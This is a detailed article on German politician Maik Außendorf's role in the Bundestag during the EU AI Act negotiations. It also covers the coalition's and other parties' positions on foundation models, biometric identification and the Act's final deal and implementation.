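# Maik Außendorf and the EU AI Act, 2021–2024

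## Außendorf's role and how Germany took part in the negotiations

Maik Außendorf is a German politician of Alliance 90/The Greens with a background in computing. He entered the Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament, in October 2021 and narrowly missed re-election in February 2025. Most of the negotiations over the AI Act, the European Union's regulation on artificial intelligence, took place during his term, when he was his parliamentary group's spokesman for digital policy. The Greens governed with the Social Democrats (SPD) and the Free Democrats (FDP) in the traffic-light coalition from December 2021 until November 2024.

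Außendorf's work was related to the AI Act, but he did not negotiate it. Federal ministries did that for Germany, and as a member of the Bundestag he could question them and vote on advice to them.

### Career and office

Außendorf was born in 1971, studied mathematics and computer science, and wrote his diploma thesis on AI, according to *Kandidatur für den Bundestag 2025* (2024), the paper in which he asked his local party to nominate him again. A speaker biography published by the analyst firm KuppingerCole for a 2022 event adds that he studied in Münster and that his thesis dealt with artificial neural networks, the technique behind today's large AI models. His first job was with Siemens in Colombia. From 1999 he worked in the Rhineland as a consultant and branch manager for Suse Linux AG, which sells a version of the free operating system Linux. Starting in 2004, he helped set up and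 run two IT firms specialising in open-source software, whose code anyone may read, change and reuse. When he was elected to the Bundestag, he sold his shares and resigned as managing director.

Außendorf joined the Greens in 2009 and sat on the city council of Bergisch Gladbach, near Cologne, from 2014 to 2021, where he spoke for the party on transport, the economy and finance. He stood for the Bundestag in 2013 and 2017 before winning a seat in 2021. There he joined the Committee on Economic Affairs and the Committee on Digital Affairs (the Digital Committee), which took the lead on the AI Act.

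The best evidence of Außendorf's office is *Digitalpolitische Prioritäten der nächsten Europäischen Kommission* (2024), a letter of 12 July 2024 from the Bundestagsfraktion Bündnis 90/Die Grünen to Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission. Six Green members signed it, Außendorf as "Sprecher für Digitalpolitik" (spokesman for digital policy). KuppingerCole had already given him that title for the 2022 event. Rebecca Lenhard, who entered the Bundestag in March 2025, has since taken over the post, according to *Rebecca Lenhard*, a profile by the Greens' party foundation, the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung.

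The other Greens who signed the letter also had some claim to speak on digital policy. Tabea Rößner signed as chair of the Digital Committee, Tobias Bacherle as the group's coordinator on it, and Konstantin von Notz as deputy leader of the whole parliamentary group. Although Außendorf was spokesman, he did not speak for the Greens in every debate. Rößner spoke for the group when the Digital Committee discussed the AI Act on 8 November 2023, and she opened for it again a week later.

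Außendorf was missing from that committee's member lists for less than three weeks in November 2023. The minutes of the Bundestag (2023) list him among the five full Green members for 14 June 2023, as does the Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 48. Sitzung* (2023) for 8 November. On 15 November, Leon Eckert has the fifth Green place instead, both in the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 49. Sitzung* (2023) and in the shorter published version, the Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 49. Sitzung* (2023). Rößner did not mention a change of members when she opened that meeting, so the reason is unknown. The Bundestag's *Protokoll der 52. Sitzung* (2023) lists Außendorf again for 29 November and no longer lists Eckert.

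Außendorf remained a member and is listed in the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 54. Sitzung* (2023) for 13 December 2023, its *Protokoll der 63. Sitzung* (2024) for 15 May 2024, and the minutes of the Bundestag (2025) for 29 January 2025. These lists don't show who attended, but there is better evidence that he was present on 13 December. At the start, Rößner asked him to pass on birthday wishes to a Green colleague who had not yet arrived, and he later had an exchange with the digital minister, Volker Wissing.

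### How the Act sorts AI by risk

The AI Act covers software that works with some degree of autonomy and derives its output, such as a prediction, text, recommendation or decision, from the input it receives. The definition excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people, according to *Maßnahmen der EU zur Regulierung von KI* (2025) by the Bundestag's research service for European affairs. The Act's rules apply to public authorities as well as companies. They apply in addition to other EU law, so a medical device that contains AI must still meet the rules for medical devices.

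The Act's requirements for a use of AI depend on the harm it could cause, an approach called "risk-based regulation". The Act defines four levels of risk.

The top level consists of uses that the Act bans. *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the European Parliament's press release on the political deal of December 2023, lists social scoring, the rating of people by their social behaviour or personal characteristics, among the prohibitions. The second level covers high-risk systems, such as those for swaying voters, which could do significant harm to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy or the rule of law. These systems must meet set requirements before they go on the market, and the deal also introduced a mandatory assessment of their effects on fundamental rights. The third level carries transparency duties, so anyone who publishes a deepfake, for instance, must disclose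 that AI made or altered it. Everything else, such as a spam filter, carries minimal risk and no special duties.

The risk level usually depends on how a technique is used, not on the technique itself. The December deal, for example, banned emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, but not everywhere. A month earlier, Ronja Kemmer of the conservative CDU/CSU had told the Digital Committee about a project in southern Germany that used emotion recognition with autistic children, and argued that such uses should remain possible.

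*AI Act der Europäischen Union* (2024), from the German AI expert network Plattform Lernende Systeme, lists real-time biometric surveillance in public spaces among the prohibited systems. This short summary is generally right but can mislead, because the European Parliament also set out exceptions for the police. With a judge's prior authorisation, they may use such systems to look for victims of abduction, prevent a specific terrorist attack or find people suspected of certain serious crimes.

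Foundation models do not fit neatly into these risk categories, since the same model can be used in both harmless and dangerous applications. The Act therefore has separate rules for them, calling them general-purpose AI models. Every developer of such a model has to write technical documentation, comply with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training material. Developers of the most powerful models, those with "systemic risk", must also test them, including by deliberately attacking them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents to the Commission and keep the models secure. Companies that break the Act's rules face fines of up to 35 million euros or 7 percent of worldwide turnover.

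### From proposal to law

The EU began with voluntary rules, the ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI that an expert group appointed by the Commission published in 2019. A white paper with options for legislation followed in February 2020. The Commission proposed the Act on 21 April 2021, when Außendorf was still a city councillor.

An EU law of this kind needs the agreement of the European Parliament, which citizens elect, and the Council of the EU, where the governments of the member states sit. Each first settles its own position. The Austrian Parliament's *Sitzung des Ständigen Unterausschusses in Angelegenheiten der Europäischen Union* (2023), an agenda for a committee meeting on EU affairs, dates the Council's position to 6 December 2022. The European Parliament adopted its position in June 2023. Negotiators for the two bodies then worked out a common text in closed talks called the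 trilogue, in which the Commission also took part. They reached a political deal on 8 December 2023.

The negotiators' deal still needed approval from the member states and the European Parliament. The member states voted on the text on 2 February 2024. In *„Ja“ zum europäischen AI Act* (2024), Parsa Marvi and Armand Zorn, the SPD members responsible for the Act, noted that day that the German government had announced it would agree. Parliament approved the Act on 13 March and the Council on 21 May (Rohrßen, *KI & CE*, 2024). The Council's last vote was a formality because the member states' ambassadors had already agreed. The Council's minutes list the Act among the "A items", which ministers adopt without debate (Council of the EU, 2024). The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

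The Act's duties apply in stages after its entry into force. The original timetable set 2 August 2026 as the start for most of the rules, according to *AI Act*, a page by the security company Trend Micro. The EU can postpone individual duties by amending the Act, so a company cannot tell from that date alone which duties bind it today.

### Who spoke for Germany

The economics and justice ministries led the German government's work on the AI Act. Robert Habeck of the Greens ran the economics ministry and Marco Buschmann of the FDP ran the justice ministry, so two of the three coalition parties shared responsibility for the Act. The Digital Committee's plan for its meeting on 13 December 2023, five days after the political deal, reflected this shared lead, with a three-minute opening statement on the Act from each ministry.

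In practice, members heard most from the economics ministry. On 8 November the justice ministry's representative was ill and nobody could replace her, so Anna Christmann, the economics ministry's commissioner for the digital economy and start-ups, answered for the government. When asked why the government's work focused so much on products and business, she replied that the Act was product regulation, which probably also explains why her ministry was in charge of it.

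Christmann was a Green member of the Bundestag and a deputy member of the same committee, but in these meetings she spoke for the government, whose position was a compromise between the Greens, the FDP and the SPD. Her answers are therefore not evidence of what the Green group wanted, let alone of what Außendorf did.

The digital ministry under Wissing, then of the FDP, handled international talks, including those in the G7, and reported to the committee on the AI Safety Summit that Britain had hosted on 1 and 2 November 2023. The division of work was not strict, since Habeck had also attended the summit, standing in for the chancellor. When Maximilian Mordhorst of the FDP asked whether the summit was influencing the negotiations on the Act, Christmann answered that it was more the other way around, according to the Bundestag's minutes of 15 November. Questions to Wissing about AI therefore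 did not necessarily go to the ministry negotiating the AI Act.

In the trilogue, the country holding the Council's rotating presidency negotiates with the European Parliament for all member states, so none of these ministries did so directly. In the second half of 2023 that country was Spain. After the deal, its state secretary for digitalisation and AI, Carme Artigas, appeared before the press with the Parliament's two lead negotiators, an Italian and a Romanian, and the French commissioner Thierry Breton. Germany could exert influence in the talks among governments over what the presidency might offer or accept. Christmann told the committee on 8 November that Germany was closer to the Parliament on some points than other member states were, and was trying to mediate. She also said that the ministries had not yet agreed on every question, with the next trilogue expected on 6 December.

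A government can also look for allies, as Germany did with France and Italy in the dispute over foundation models. Allies help because blocking a law in the Council normally takes at least four states with more than 35 percent of the EU's population. The three countries easily met the population threshold but were one state short.

### What the Bundestag could do

The Bundestag's strongest means of influencing the negotiations was Article 23 of the Basic Law, the German constitution. Its third paragraph requires the government to let the Bundestag state an opinion before the government takes part in EU lawmaking, and to take that opinion into account in the negotiations. The opinion is not binding, and adopting one requires a majority, which the government normally has.

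On 8 November 2023, a month before the deal on the AI Act, the Digital Committee considered a motion from the left-wing party Die Linke for an opinion on the Act. The committee recommended that the Bundestag reject the motion. Every other group, including the Greens, voted against it. The Bundestag's minutes record the result by group, not by name, so they do not show how Außendorf voted or whether he was present. The committee also asked the economics ministry for a further report, due by the week of the final trilogue.

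The CDU/CSU, the largest opposition group, had its own motion with detailed proposals for Germany's negotiating position. Reinhard Brandl presented it to the committee on 15 November and conceded that circumstances had changed since his group wrote it. The committee's report on the motion, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales* (Bundestag, 2023), is dated 27 November, less than two weeks before the deal.

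That left questions, for which there was little time. In the debates on the Act, each group had three minutes per round, including the government's answers. On 8 November, Petra Sitte of Die Linke, who was used to a different committee's rules, used all her time for a speech and a string of questions, leaving none for a reply. The chair gave Christmann two minutes at the end to answer everyone. With one speaker per group in such a round, four of the five full Green members would say nothing, so we can infer very little about Außendorf's views from his silence in a debate on the Act.

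The Bundestag still had decisions to make once the text was final. As a regulation, the Act applies directly without being written into German law, but each country has to choose the authorities that supervise it. Marvi had argued in November that it was too early to name one before the text was final. On 15 May 2024, the day the ambassadors in Brussels cleared the Act for the Council's last vote, the Digital Committee held a public hearing on what the Act left to national lawmakers to decide. Außendorf was again on the list of members.

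## What Außendorf himself said

Außendorf's clearest recorded remarks in a discussion that touched on the AI Act come from the Digital Committee's meeting on 13 December 2023, five days after the political deal. He defended how the government had divided up digital policy, including its work on the Act, but did not say what he thought of the deal.

### The exchange with Reinhard Brandl

The committee discussed the Act first. Franziska Brantner, a Green state secretary at the economics ministry, and Klaus Meyer-Cabri, a head of department at the justice ministry, reported on the deal and answered questions. Rößner and Bacherle asked the Greens' questions in both rounds.

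The full Bundestag minutes show that Außendorf spoke after the debate on the Act. The *Protokollauszug der 54. Sitzung* (2023), the Bundestag's extract with the public part of the meeting, makes it look as if he spoke before it, because it prints the items in agenda order. Wissing's report stood earlier on the agenda, but the committee heard him last because he could not come until 16:15. The extract also lists Leon Eckert as a member in Außendorf's place, even though it prints what Außendorf said.

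Brandl, of the CDU/CSU, addressed Wissing before Außendorf did. He complained that Germany was slow to digitalise partly because the government had divided responsibility for it among ministries. He gave the Act as an example, since the committee had just discussed it with two other ministries and the digital ministry had played no part. Brandl said he agreed with what Wissing had told the press about the Act, but saw no sign that Wissing's views had influenced the negotiations. Wissing rejected this, citing his work in the G7 on a code of conduct for AI developers, which he said was also meant to prepare the talks on the Act.

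Außendorf responded to Brandl before putting any question to the minister. He said that Brandl had criticised the spread of "Digitalkompetenz" across the ministries. The word can mean either expertise in digital matters or authority over them. Außendorf replied, "ich bin froh, dass das so ist" (I am glad that it is so), arguing that each of the government representatives who had been there that day had achieved more than the former minister of state for digital affairs from Brandl's camp. He did not name her, but Dorothee Bär of the CSU had held that post until 2021.

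The representatives Außendorf praised were presumably Brantner, Meyer-Cabri and their staff, who had worked on the Act. This praise is the closest he came to a verdict on the Act, but it is weak evidence of what he thought of it. He was comparing them with a predecessor, in reply to an opposition attack in a livestreamed meeting, and he could have said the same while disliking parts of the deal.

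He also didn't answer Brandl's more specific complaint. The exchange doesn't show whether Außendorf would have regretted or welcomed it if Wissing's views had failed to reach the negotiators. His remark about ministries also doesn't indicate how he wanted Germany to supervise the Act, a separate question that Rößner had raised earlier that afternoon.

### His questions to Wissing

The Greens had five minutes with Wissing. The committee dropped a planned second round because several parliamentary groups were meeting at 17:00. Außendorf asked about three topics, none of which was AI.

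Außendorf began with the staff of the MIG, the state company that administers federal subsidies for mobile-phone masts. Wissing had just said that it would close at the end of 2025. Außendorf noted that the first masts were now in service and remarked that, unusually, the better the company worked, the sooner it would close. He asked whether its highly qualified employees could keep working for the federal government. Wissing was confident that they would find good positions because skilled workers were scarce, but he had no concrete plans.

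Außendorf then turned to the government's digital strategy, where he saw clear progress. He asked how work with its advisory board was going and whether the think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, which was measuring the strategy's effects, had any first results. Wissing praised the board's range of members and its controversial discussions. His head of department, Benjamin Brake, added that from the following year the board would group projects with similar problems, such as the many data platforms. Neither reported any results from the think tank.

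In the last question, Außendorf asked whether the strategy's "lever projects", which are supposed to make other projects easier, were already speeding up other work. He said the government needed digital systems for smart electricity meters, online public services and payments under the planned basic child allowance. Wissing said yes, and named electronic identity and the availability of data as the most urgent tasks.

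Außendorf could have asked about the Act, since Wissing had mentioned it in his opening statement. The next speaker, Maximilian Funke-Kaiser of the FDP, did ask about it. Außendorf most likely didn't because the Greens had divided the work, and Rößner and Bacherle had already questioned the ministries that dealt with the negotiations. Wissing would probably not have said much anyway. He told Funke-Kaiser that he could not give a final assessment of the deal because the text was not yet available.

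The minutes of that day therefore contain no statement by Außendorf on risk levels, foundation models, biometric identification or the final text. He may have commented elsewhere, such as in plenary debates, in interviews or on a personal website.

### Open source

Außendorf spent years in open-source companies, so open source is the part of the Act he seems most likely to have an opinion on. People who publish an AI model for anyone to use cannot control what others do with it, which raises the question of how far the Act's duties should apply to them.

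Answering a question at the committee's hearing on the Act on 26 September 2022, Patrick Glauner, a professor of AI in Deggendorf, warned that recent changes to the draft could make open-source developers liable for other people's misuse of their work. For example, he said, students who programmed linear regression, a very simple statistical method, and put the code online would be liable if a stranger later used it for something harmful. He expected developers to respond by no longer contributing or by hiding behind pseudonyms, and companies to stop releasing their software.

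Außendorf took neither of the Greens' two question rounds at that hearing, according to the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 17. Sitzung* (2022). Bacherle and Sabine Grützmacher took them, although Grützmacher was only a deputy member of the committee at the time and Außendorf was a full member. Neither Bacherle nor Grützmacher asked about open source.

Open source came up twice more on 13 December 2023. Barbara Benkstein of the AfD asked the ministries about the Act's exemption for open-source models. Later Anke Domscheit-Berg, who no longer belonged to a parliamentary group, told Wissing that only 0.5 percent of his ministry's software development contracts were for open source, and asked whether he wanted to raise that share. By then Außendorf had used his five minutes. The Bundestag extract contains no statement by him on either point.

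Außendorf's background as an open-source entrepreneur doesn't show what he thought of an exemption. He might have supported it because it lets volunteers and small firms keep publishing their work, but he might equally have objected that large companies could use it to escape their duties.

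## What the Greens and the coalition said about the disputed rules and the final deal

Other Greens spoke at length about the disputed parts of the Act, and they disagreed most over foundation models. Greens in the economics ministry defended the government's case for light regulation, while Greens in the European Parliament had worked for graduated rules in the law itself. None of these positions can be taken as Außendorf's own.

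### Should every foundation model count as high-risk?

In the motion that the Digital Committee debated on 8 November 2023, Die Linke wanted the government to push for all foundation models to count as high-risk systems. Developers would then have had to meet the Act's strict requirements before releasing a model, however people later used it. Die Linke also wanted a public authority to check high-risk systems before they reached the market. A week later, Christmann rejected such outside checks, saying that doing without them was a basic principle of the Act.

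Rößner rejected the blanket label on behalf of the Greens. According to the Bundestag minutes, she said that foundation models needed a balanced and more flexible solution that could adapt to future developments, and that the motion went too far on this central question. She backed the European Parliament Greens' proposals for a risk-based approach to such models, like that of the Digital Services Act, the EU law that places the heaviest duties on the largest online platforms. When Kemmer of the CDU/CSU complained that Die Linke cared only about regulation, Rößner replied that companies wanted clear rules too. She said only about 15 percent of them used AI, and more would probably do so if they knew where they stood legally.

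The SPD also voted against the motion, but for other reasons. Marvi did not mention the high-risk demand. He liked the passages on transparency and labelling, thought the government was already pressing for disclosure of AI's energy use, and wanted stronger copyright rules than Die Linke had proposed. He said the Act itself should require developers to disclose their use of protected works, as the European Parliament had demanded.

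Maximilian Funke-Kaiser of the FDP was much harsher, calling the motion the epitome of hostility to technology and predicting that a high-risk label would drive the development of foundation models out of Europe. Kemmer objected more narrowly that the Act classifies AI by its use, so applying the label to every model regardless of use would contradict that approach.

The federal government had taken nearly the same view that summer. In written answers to Die Linke, it called a blanket high-risk label for generative AI inappropriate because people use such systems in many fields (Bundesregierung, 2023). It was still considering special requirements, which it said must be proportionate and not discourage development in Europe.

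Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, drew the opposite conclusion from this argument. She told journalists at a briefing on 7 December that if a model has so many uses that nobody can foresee the risks, it is high-risk by definition. The Science Media Center's *AI Act – aktueller Stand und Ausblick* (2023), the transcript of that briefing, also records her saying that when a spring is contaminated with lead, it makes little sense to force every household to install a filter and leave the spring alone. Her point is strongest for flaws that every application inherits from the model, such as bias, and weaker for harms that depend on how a customer uses the model, which its developer may know very little about. Wachter wanted duties at every stage, including for the people who use the finished product.

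### The German-French-Italian paper

The government's alternative began with a meeting of the German, French and Italian economics ministers in Rome. Officials then agreed on a text within the German government and with France and Italy, and sent it to the Spanish Council presidency. Brandl later asked which ministry had written it, and Meyer-Cabri of the justice ministry answered that it was a paper of the whole government, so the Greens, the SPD and the FDP all shared responsibility for it.

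The three countries circulated the paper on 18 November 2023. According to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, they argued that the risks lie in how people apply AI, not in the technology itself. They therefore wanted the Act to regulate uses, and developers of foundation models to follow a code of conduct under "mandatory self-regulation". Developers would publish technical data sheets on their models, covering intended uses and the results of bias tests. A European body would draw up guidelines. Companies would face no sanctions at first, and later only after repeated breaches of the code.

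Three days before the paper circulated, Christmann had told the Digital Committee that the government wanted to separate the development of a model from its application. Under this approach, developers would have to be transparent and provide some general information, while the main part of the Act would deal with applications. She saw common ground with the European Parliament on transparency, but the Parliament wanted the law itself to include the rules for models. Brando Benifei, one of its two lead negotiators, said that same day that he did not want to delegate the matter to a future AI body.

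Germany also had an industrial motive. Brandl told the committee that 73 percent of large models came from the United States, 15 percent from China and very few from Europe. Joana Cotar, who belonged to no parliamentary group, confronted Christmann with an accusation from the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio that Germany and France were torpedoing the negotiations to protect national champions, such as the German developer Aleph Alpha. Britain had just chosen Bengio to chair an international panel on AI risks. Christmann rejected the charge of sabotage but more or less conceded the motive. According to the Bundestag minutes, Christmann replied that the government wanted a quick agreement and the best conditions for those developing models in Europe.

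Philipp Hacker, a law professor in Frankfurt (Oder) who spoke at the same briefing as Wachter, had opposed the paper from the start. He argued that nobody can enforce self-regulation, because a company that no longer likes the rules can leave, and gave Twitter under Elon Musk as an example. This is a good argument against a voluntary code, but the three governments had called theirs mandatory. Even if companies could not leave, they would face no penalty for a first breach, and a model can spread widely before a regulator has counted enough breaches to act.

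Hacker also doubted that binding rules would hurt European developers much. He cited a study by the Future Society, a think tank, which estimated that developing a top model cost around 60 million euros and that complying with rules like the Parliament's would cost about 1 percent of that. He thought Aleph Alpha and its French competitor Mistral could afford to comply, since the rules mostly required what good developers did anyway.

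The paper was awkward for the Greens. Rößner had endorsed her European colleagues' approach on 8 November, and ten days later a government that included her party proposed to keep binding duties for models out of the Act. Brantner, who like Christmann was a Green in Habeck's ministry, played down the conflict once the negotiations were over. She told the committee on 13 December that the government had never wanted to leave models unregulated and had wanted codes of practice for the smaller ones. That is hard to reconcile with Agence Europe's account of the paper, which describes no such split between large and small models. Her claim holds only if a mandatory code counts as regulation, which is presumably what she meant.

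### Biometric identification

Germany wanted a stricter law on remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features) than most member states did. It sought an EU-wide ban on real-time identification in public spaces, but did not want EU law to ban retrospective identification, in which investigators search existing recordings, for instance to evaluate evidence.

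Die Linke saw this as a breach of the coalition agreement. Sitte said on 8 November that the government was letting in facial recognition "through the back door" and opening the way to blanket surveillance of public space. The federal government had already denied this in August. It argued that the coalition agreement rejected biometric recording "for surveillance purposes" and that Germany was only asking the EU not to rule out retrospective use. German police would still need a legal basis compatible with the constitution.

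A week after Sitte's speech, Domscheit-Berg, then still of Die Linke, asked the ministries when real time ends and whether a search half a minute later would count as retrospective. Malte Büttner of the justice ministry answered that real time ends when the recording is complete. Domscheit-Berg objected that this could be a second later. Büttner replied that a recording is not complete after each frame, and that a system that treated every frame as a finished recording in order to identify everyone in it would still be working in real time. He considered the difference in purpose more important, since real-time systems identify huge numbers of people, whereas a retrospective search starts with a specific case and looks for a specific person.

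The exchange unsettled Armand Zorn of the SPD, who dropped his prepared questions to ask how the law could separate the two. Christmann said the government wanted to prevent mass surveillance without cause, and that a retrospective search needed a concrete reason, such as a particular criminal investigation. Zorn asked twice whether such a search would also need a judge's approval, but didn't get a direct answer.

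Domscheit-Berg then described a case that the distinction does not cover. Cameras record every demonstration, market square and department store. The next day a police officer checks the footage against a database of wanted offenders. The police have a reason for this search because they are looking for particular people, but it requires the state to store images of everyone else. She expected more cameras, more storage and a chilling effect on people who had done nothing wrong.

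Büttner conceded that the Act could not fully prevent this. He said it does not regulate video surveillance, and each country decides how much to allow. German law would require a judge's approval for retrospective searches, depending on how serious the intrusion was, and the courts would have to settle borderline cases. His answer describes the Act's scope fairly, but it means that the protection Domscheit-Berg wanted depended on German legislation that the government had not yet drafted.

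On 8 November, Rößner of the Greens called for a ban on facial recognition in public spaces, without distinguishing between real-time and retrospective use. A week later, she cited the CDU/CSU's silence on biometric mass surveillance as one reason to reject its motion on the Act. Maximilian Mordhorst of the FDP agreed with much of the motion but also found it too weak on civil liberties. The coalition parties and Die Linke voted it down, and the AfD abstained.

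Germany did not get its full ban. Meyer-Cabri reported on 13 December that most governments in the Council had taken a different view, including France, which was worried about security at the Olympic Games. He was still fairly satisfied, because the exceptions for real-time identification were narrow and a judge would apparently have to approve retrospective searches as well. Member states could also adopt stricter rules. Domscheit-Berg asked for a yes or no on whether Germany would do so, and Brantner said it was too early to tell.

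Once in opposition, the Greens took a firmer line than the government they had belonged to. *Vertrauenswürdige Künstliche Intelligenz ermöglichen* (Lenhard, von Notz and colleagues, 2025), the group's motion 21/2349, called for a German ban on AI-based identification in public spaces, both in real time and retrospectively. It left open a narrow exception for identifying individual suspects after the most serious crimes, for example by comparing images with the internet, if this proved technically possible within the law. Brantner, who had defended the government's line in 2023, signed the motion.

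### What the deal did with foundation models

The negotiators split foundation models into two tiers, with stricter duties for those that carry "systemic risk". This was closer to the graduated approach Rößner had supported than to the blanket label Die Linke wanted.

A model falls under the stricter rules if training it takes more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total. A floating-point operation is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Funke-Kaiser asked which models were above the threshold at the time. Brantner said the ministry had heard of two, "ChatGPT 4" (GPT-4, the OpenAI model behind the chatbot) and Google's Gemini.

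Spain had first proposed a threshold of 10^26, ten times as high, which Hacker thought would probably miss all existing models. He preferred 10^24, to ensure that it covered the best models of the day. He also considered the lower tier too weak, since models well short of GPT-4 could still help someone write malware or plan an attack with biological weapons.

Marvi worried instead that computation was the wrong measure. He said that developers were moving towards smaller models and that the law could have counted users. Brantner replied that user numbers might well become one of several criteria, and that the EU could update the threshold without another trilogue. Developers can estimate computation before release, when a model has no users to count. But it measures the effort put into a model, and a small model used by malicious people may do more harm than a large one with few users.

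Brandl and Brantner disagreed about how much the three-country paper had influenced the deal. Brandl thought most of it had not made it in. Brantner said the paper had made a very noticeable difference, and Meyer-Cabri added that models without systemic risk now faced less regulation than the Parliament had intended. Both sides had a point. The governments lost on the main issue, because the duties are in the law and companies can be fined for breaking them, but they got codes of practice that developers can use to meet those duties, and lighter rules for most models.

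### Reactions to the deal

On 13 December nobody in the committee had an official final text, so most verdicts came with reservations. Brantner's verdict was "positive so far". She was pleased that the Act left out research and development and provided for regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test AI under supervision. Germany had pushed for these in particular. She told Barbara Benkstein of the AfD that no country ever gets 100 percent of its own position, and the ministry had feared a worse result in the preceding weeks.

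When Benkstein asked about the exemption for open-source models, Brantner said the texts she knew contained a significant one and the government was critical of it. She gave no reasons, but her ministry had discussed them in November. Daniela Brönstrup, a head of department there, reported that Habeck had raised the subject at the British summit because he thought openness was valuable but could also give attackers a way in. Hacker likewise wanted open-source models to meet the minimum standards, since people can misuse them just as they can other models.

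In the November debate, Rößner had stressed the opposite danger, relaying the fear that new rules would favour companies with closed models at the expense of openness and security. Neither of the two leading Greens gave the committee a worked-out position on how far the exemption should go. In their 2025 motion, the Greens asked the government to include the open-source community explicitly in its measures to promote innovation.

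Thomas Jarzombek of the CDU/CSU gave the harshest verdict, calling the deal the "worst of both worlds". He said it created an infrastructure for biometric identification while smothering foundation models in bureaucracy. He also worried that developers might have to give the Commission trade secrets, such as their data and model weights. Brantner denied that there was excessive bureaucracy, saying that foundation models faced only transparency duties, which was roughly true of the lower tier but not of models with systemic risk. Mordhorst welcomed what he said was the first clear statement against biometric surveillance he had heard from the CDU/CSU.

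Rößner told Jarzombek that the Greens saw the deal differently and thought it right that the negotiations had ended, above all because this gave companies and citizens legal certainty. She was concerned about enforcement, because Germany had about 200 offices responsible for product safety and had already struggled to organise supervision under the Digital Services Act. Bacherle, the other Green to speak, thanked the ministries for averting threatened blockades in the negotiations, but found it worrying that biometric surveillance had been up for discussion at all.

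Wissing was the most reserved member of the government. He told the committee that Europe should not become the most strictly regulated market, according to the Bundestag minutes. He promised to engage with the next steps constructively but "not uncritically". He preferred the G7 code of conduct because it would apply the same standards internationally.

### Germany's approval and what followed

Wissing's reservations mattered because the coalition needed a common position before Germany could vote yes. In mid-January 2024, France and Germany still wanted to reopen the rules on general-purpose AI because they feared strict rules would harm their leading AI companies. If both had refused to agree, the deal might have failed in the Council.

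Wissing gave way on 30 January. He spoke of "an acceptable compromise" and said he had secured improvements for small and medium-sized companies, Mangin reported that day in *Artificial intelligence* for Agence Europe. The FDP dropped its objections. Table.Media's *AI Act: Germany agrees to compromise after all* (2024) reported that the economics and justice ministries then announced Germany would vote yes, and presented the outcome as a defeat for Wissing. It is not obvious what had changed since December, because the main features of the deal were the same and the improvements he mentioned concerned smaller companies, not the rules for large models that had divided the governments.

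Germany voted for the text on 2 February. Marvi and Zorn were relieved that the government was finally united, and said it would have been disastrous to throw away the results of years of negotiation. They also wanted Germany to adopt stricter national rules where the Act allowed them, especially on biometric identification and in the workplace.

In a motion of October 2025, the Greens asked the government to submit a German implementing law to the Bundestag before the end of that year. The committee's report on the motion, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026), is dated 10 June 2026, and the Bundestag passed the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) the next day. The law made the Federal Network Agency, which also regulates telecommunications and energy networks, the central supervisor for AI,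 according to ntv's *Bundesnetzagentur wird zentrale Aufsichtsbehörde für Künstliche Intelligenz in Deutschland* (2026). In a later Bundestag motion, the Greens still described their 2025 demands as necessary.
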